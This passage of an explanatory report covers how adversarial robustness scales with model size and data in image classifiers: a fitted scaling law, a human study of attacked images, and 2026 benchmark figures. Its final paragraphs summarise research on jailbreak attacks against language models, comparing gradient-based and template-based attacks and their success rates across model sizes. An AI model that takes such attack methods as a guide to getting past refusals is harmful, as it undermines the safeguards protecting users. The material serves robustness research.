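where A, B, E, α and β are constants, and B and E depend on the quality of the images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. Neither kind of growth reduces E.

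According to the formula, the best model size p and number of images n grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. If computation grows by a factor of 100, the best p grows by a factor of about 9 and the best n by about 11. For the worst generator, a different fit gave factors of about 29 for p and 3.5 for n, because additional bad images help less.

The formula implied that the previous leading network, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a 79-million-parameter network on more images with the same amount of computation, and it reached 71.59%. This is some of the most direct evidence about network size in real robust training.

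Their best network was trained on a mix of real images and 500 million synthetic ones, 300 million of them distinct. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, which was also above the previous best.

For 300 million images, nd is about 920 billion, or 9 billion with an effective dimension of 30. The networks in these experiments have far fewer parameters. But a network that sees each image only once or twice has little chance to memorise noise, so the law again has little bearing on it. The fitted term A/p^α does describe how smaller networks perform worse, but nobody has derived it from the law, and it does not include d.

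The formula also predicts that, with a perfect generator, robust accuracy would level off near 90% as the network and the number of images grow without limit. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Part of this computation goes to the attacks, since one step of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

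The record run took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. If the best size kept growing as the formula suggests, a network trained with a billion times as much computation would have several trillion parameters, far above nd for the original 50,000 images. This estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude from experiments on one family of networks, and a better architecture or training method could change it completely.

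### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

To find out why the predicted accuracy stops at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The three people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming they would also label the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted plateau.

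The people did much better on the unaltered versions of the same images, so the attack had changed what they saw. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of them, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

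Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, so they account for a noticeable share of its robust error, but most of the error remains. The test involved only three people, all from the research team. The attacks were designed to fool the network, and attacks aimed at people might have lowered human accuracy further.

Yang and colleagues' measurements suggested that CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but these measurements compared only unaltered images. If a perturbation makes a picture of a horse look like another animal, any answer other than "horse" still counts as an error under the standard definition of robust error. A larger network could learn to answer "horse", but that answer would not match what people see in the picture.

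Robust networks also classify some images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of their four ImageNet networks give different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images made for pairs that included it, each network matched an individual person's choices about half the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choices at least 85% of the time. Networks can evidently be accurate within a small radius of real photographs while their class boundaries elsewhere vary widely.

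### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Progress on the standard benchmarks has been slow since then. The table lists the most robust models in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, which does not include the billion-parameter ImageNet network.

| Dataset | Attack | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
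| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models and the newest entry in the public ranking that Bunzel used date from 2024. All four models use the technique from *MeanSparse*, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. The first model is Bartoldson and colleagues' record network with this technique added. The technique raised the network's AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6 points without making it larger or training it on more images. By Debenedetti and colleagues' formula, the same gain would take about eight times as much computation.

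There appears to be no higher published figure for CIFAR-10 from 2025 or 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still uses the unmodified 2024 network as its strongest baseline for that dataset. The lack of newer records may be partly due to a loss of interest in small images, or the cost of such runs, so it isn't good evidence that robust accuracy has reached a limit.

### Larger models without adversarial training

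Size can also help networks that were never trained on attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models with changes such as overlaid patterns, corruptions and unusual artistic styles, which had no size limit but left the object recognisable. The attacks' success rate fell by about 13 percentage points with a tenfold increase in model size, and by about 3 points with a tenfold increase in training images. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some models trained on well-chosen images were more robust than others trained on far more data.

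Size improves robustness less consistently in language models. An attack on a language model is usually a prompt written to get an answer the model was trained to refuse. Howe and colleagues studied how robustness to these attacks changes with scale, and Zimmerli and colleagues summarise that work as showing that larger models are not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, attackers currently gain more from extra computation than defenders do, although larger models make better use of defensive training.

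*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. Between models of 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from the same family, the amount rose about twentyfold for an attack that uses the model's gradients, but less than threefold for one that needs little computation because it relies on ready-made templates. Part of the increase arises because a model 14 times as large takes more computation to run. With a limit of ten attempts, the gradient attack's success rate fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one, while the template attack's fell from 99% to 94%.

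The theorems about nd parameters don't apply directly to such attacks. They concern small movements of a point in a normed space, whereas an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt, and no radius r separates allowed changes from forbidden ones. A prompt can also have many acceptable answers, so the model has no single label to preserve. One could apply the theorems to the vectors that represent words inside the model, but only after showing that those vectors satisfy isoperimetry or a similar condition. Even then, we would learn little from a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a model with standard attention layers, because that constant is already infinite.
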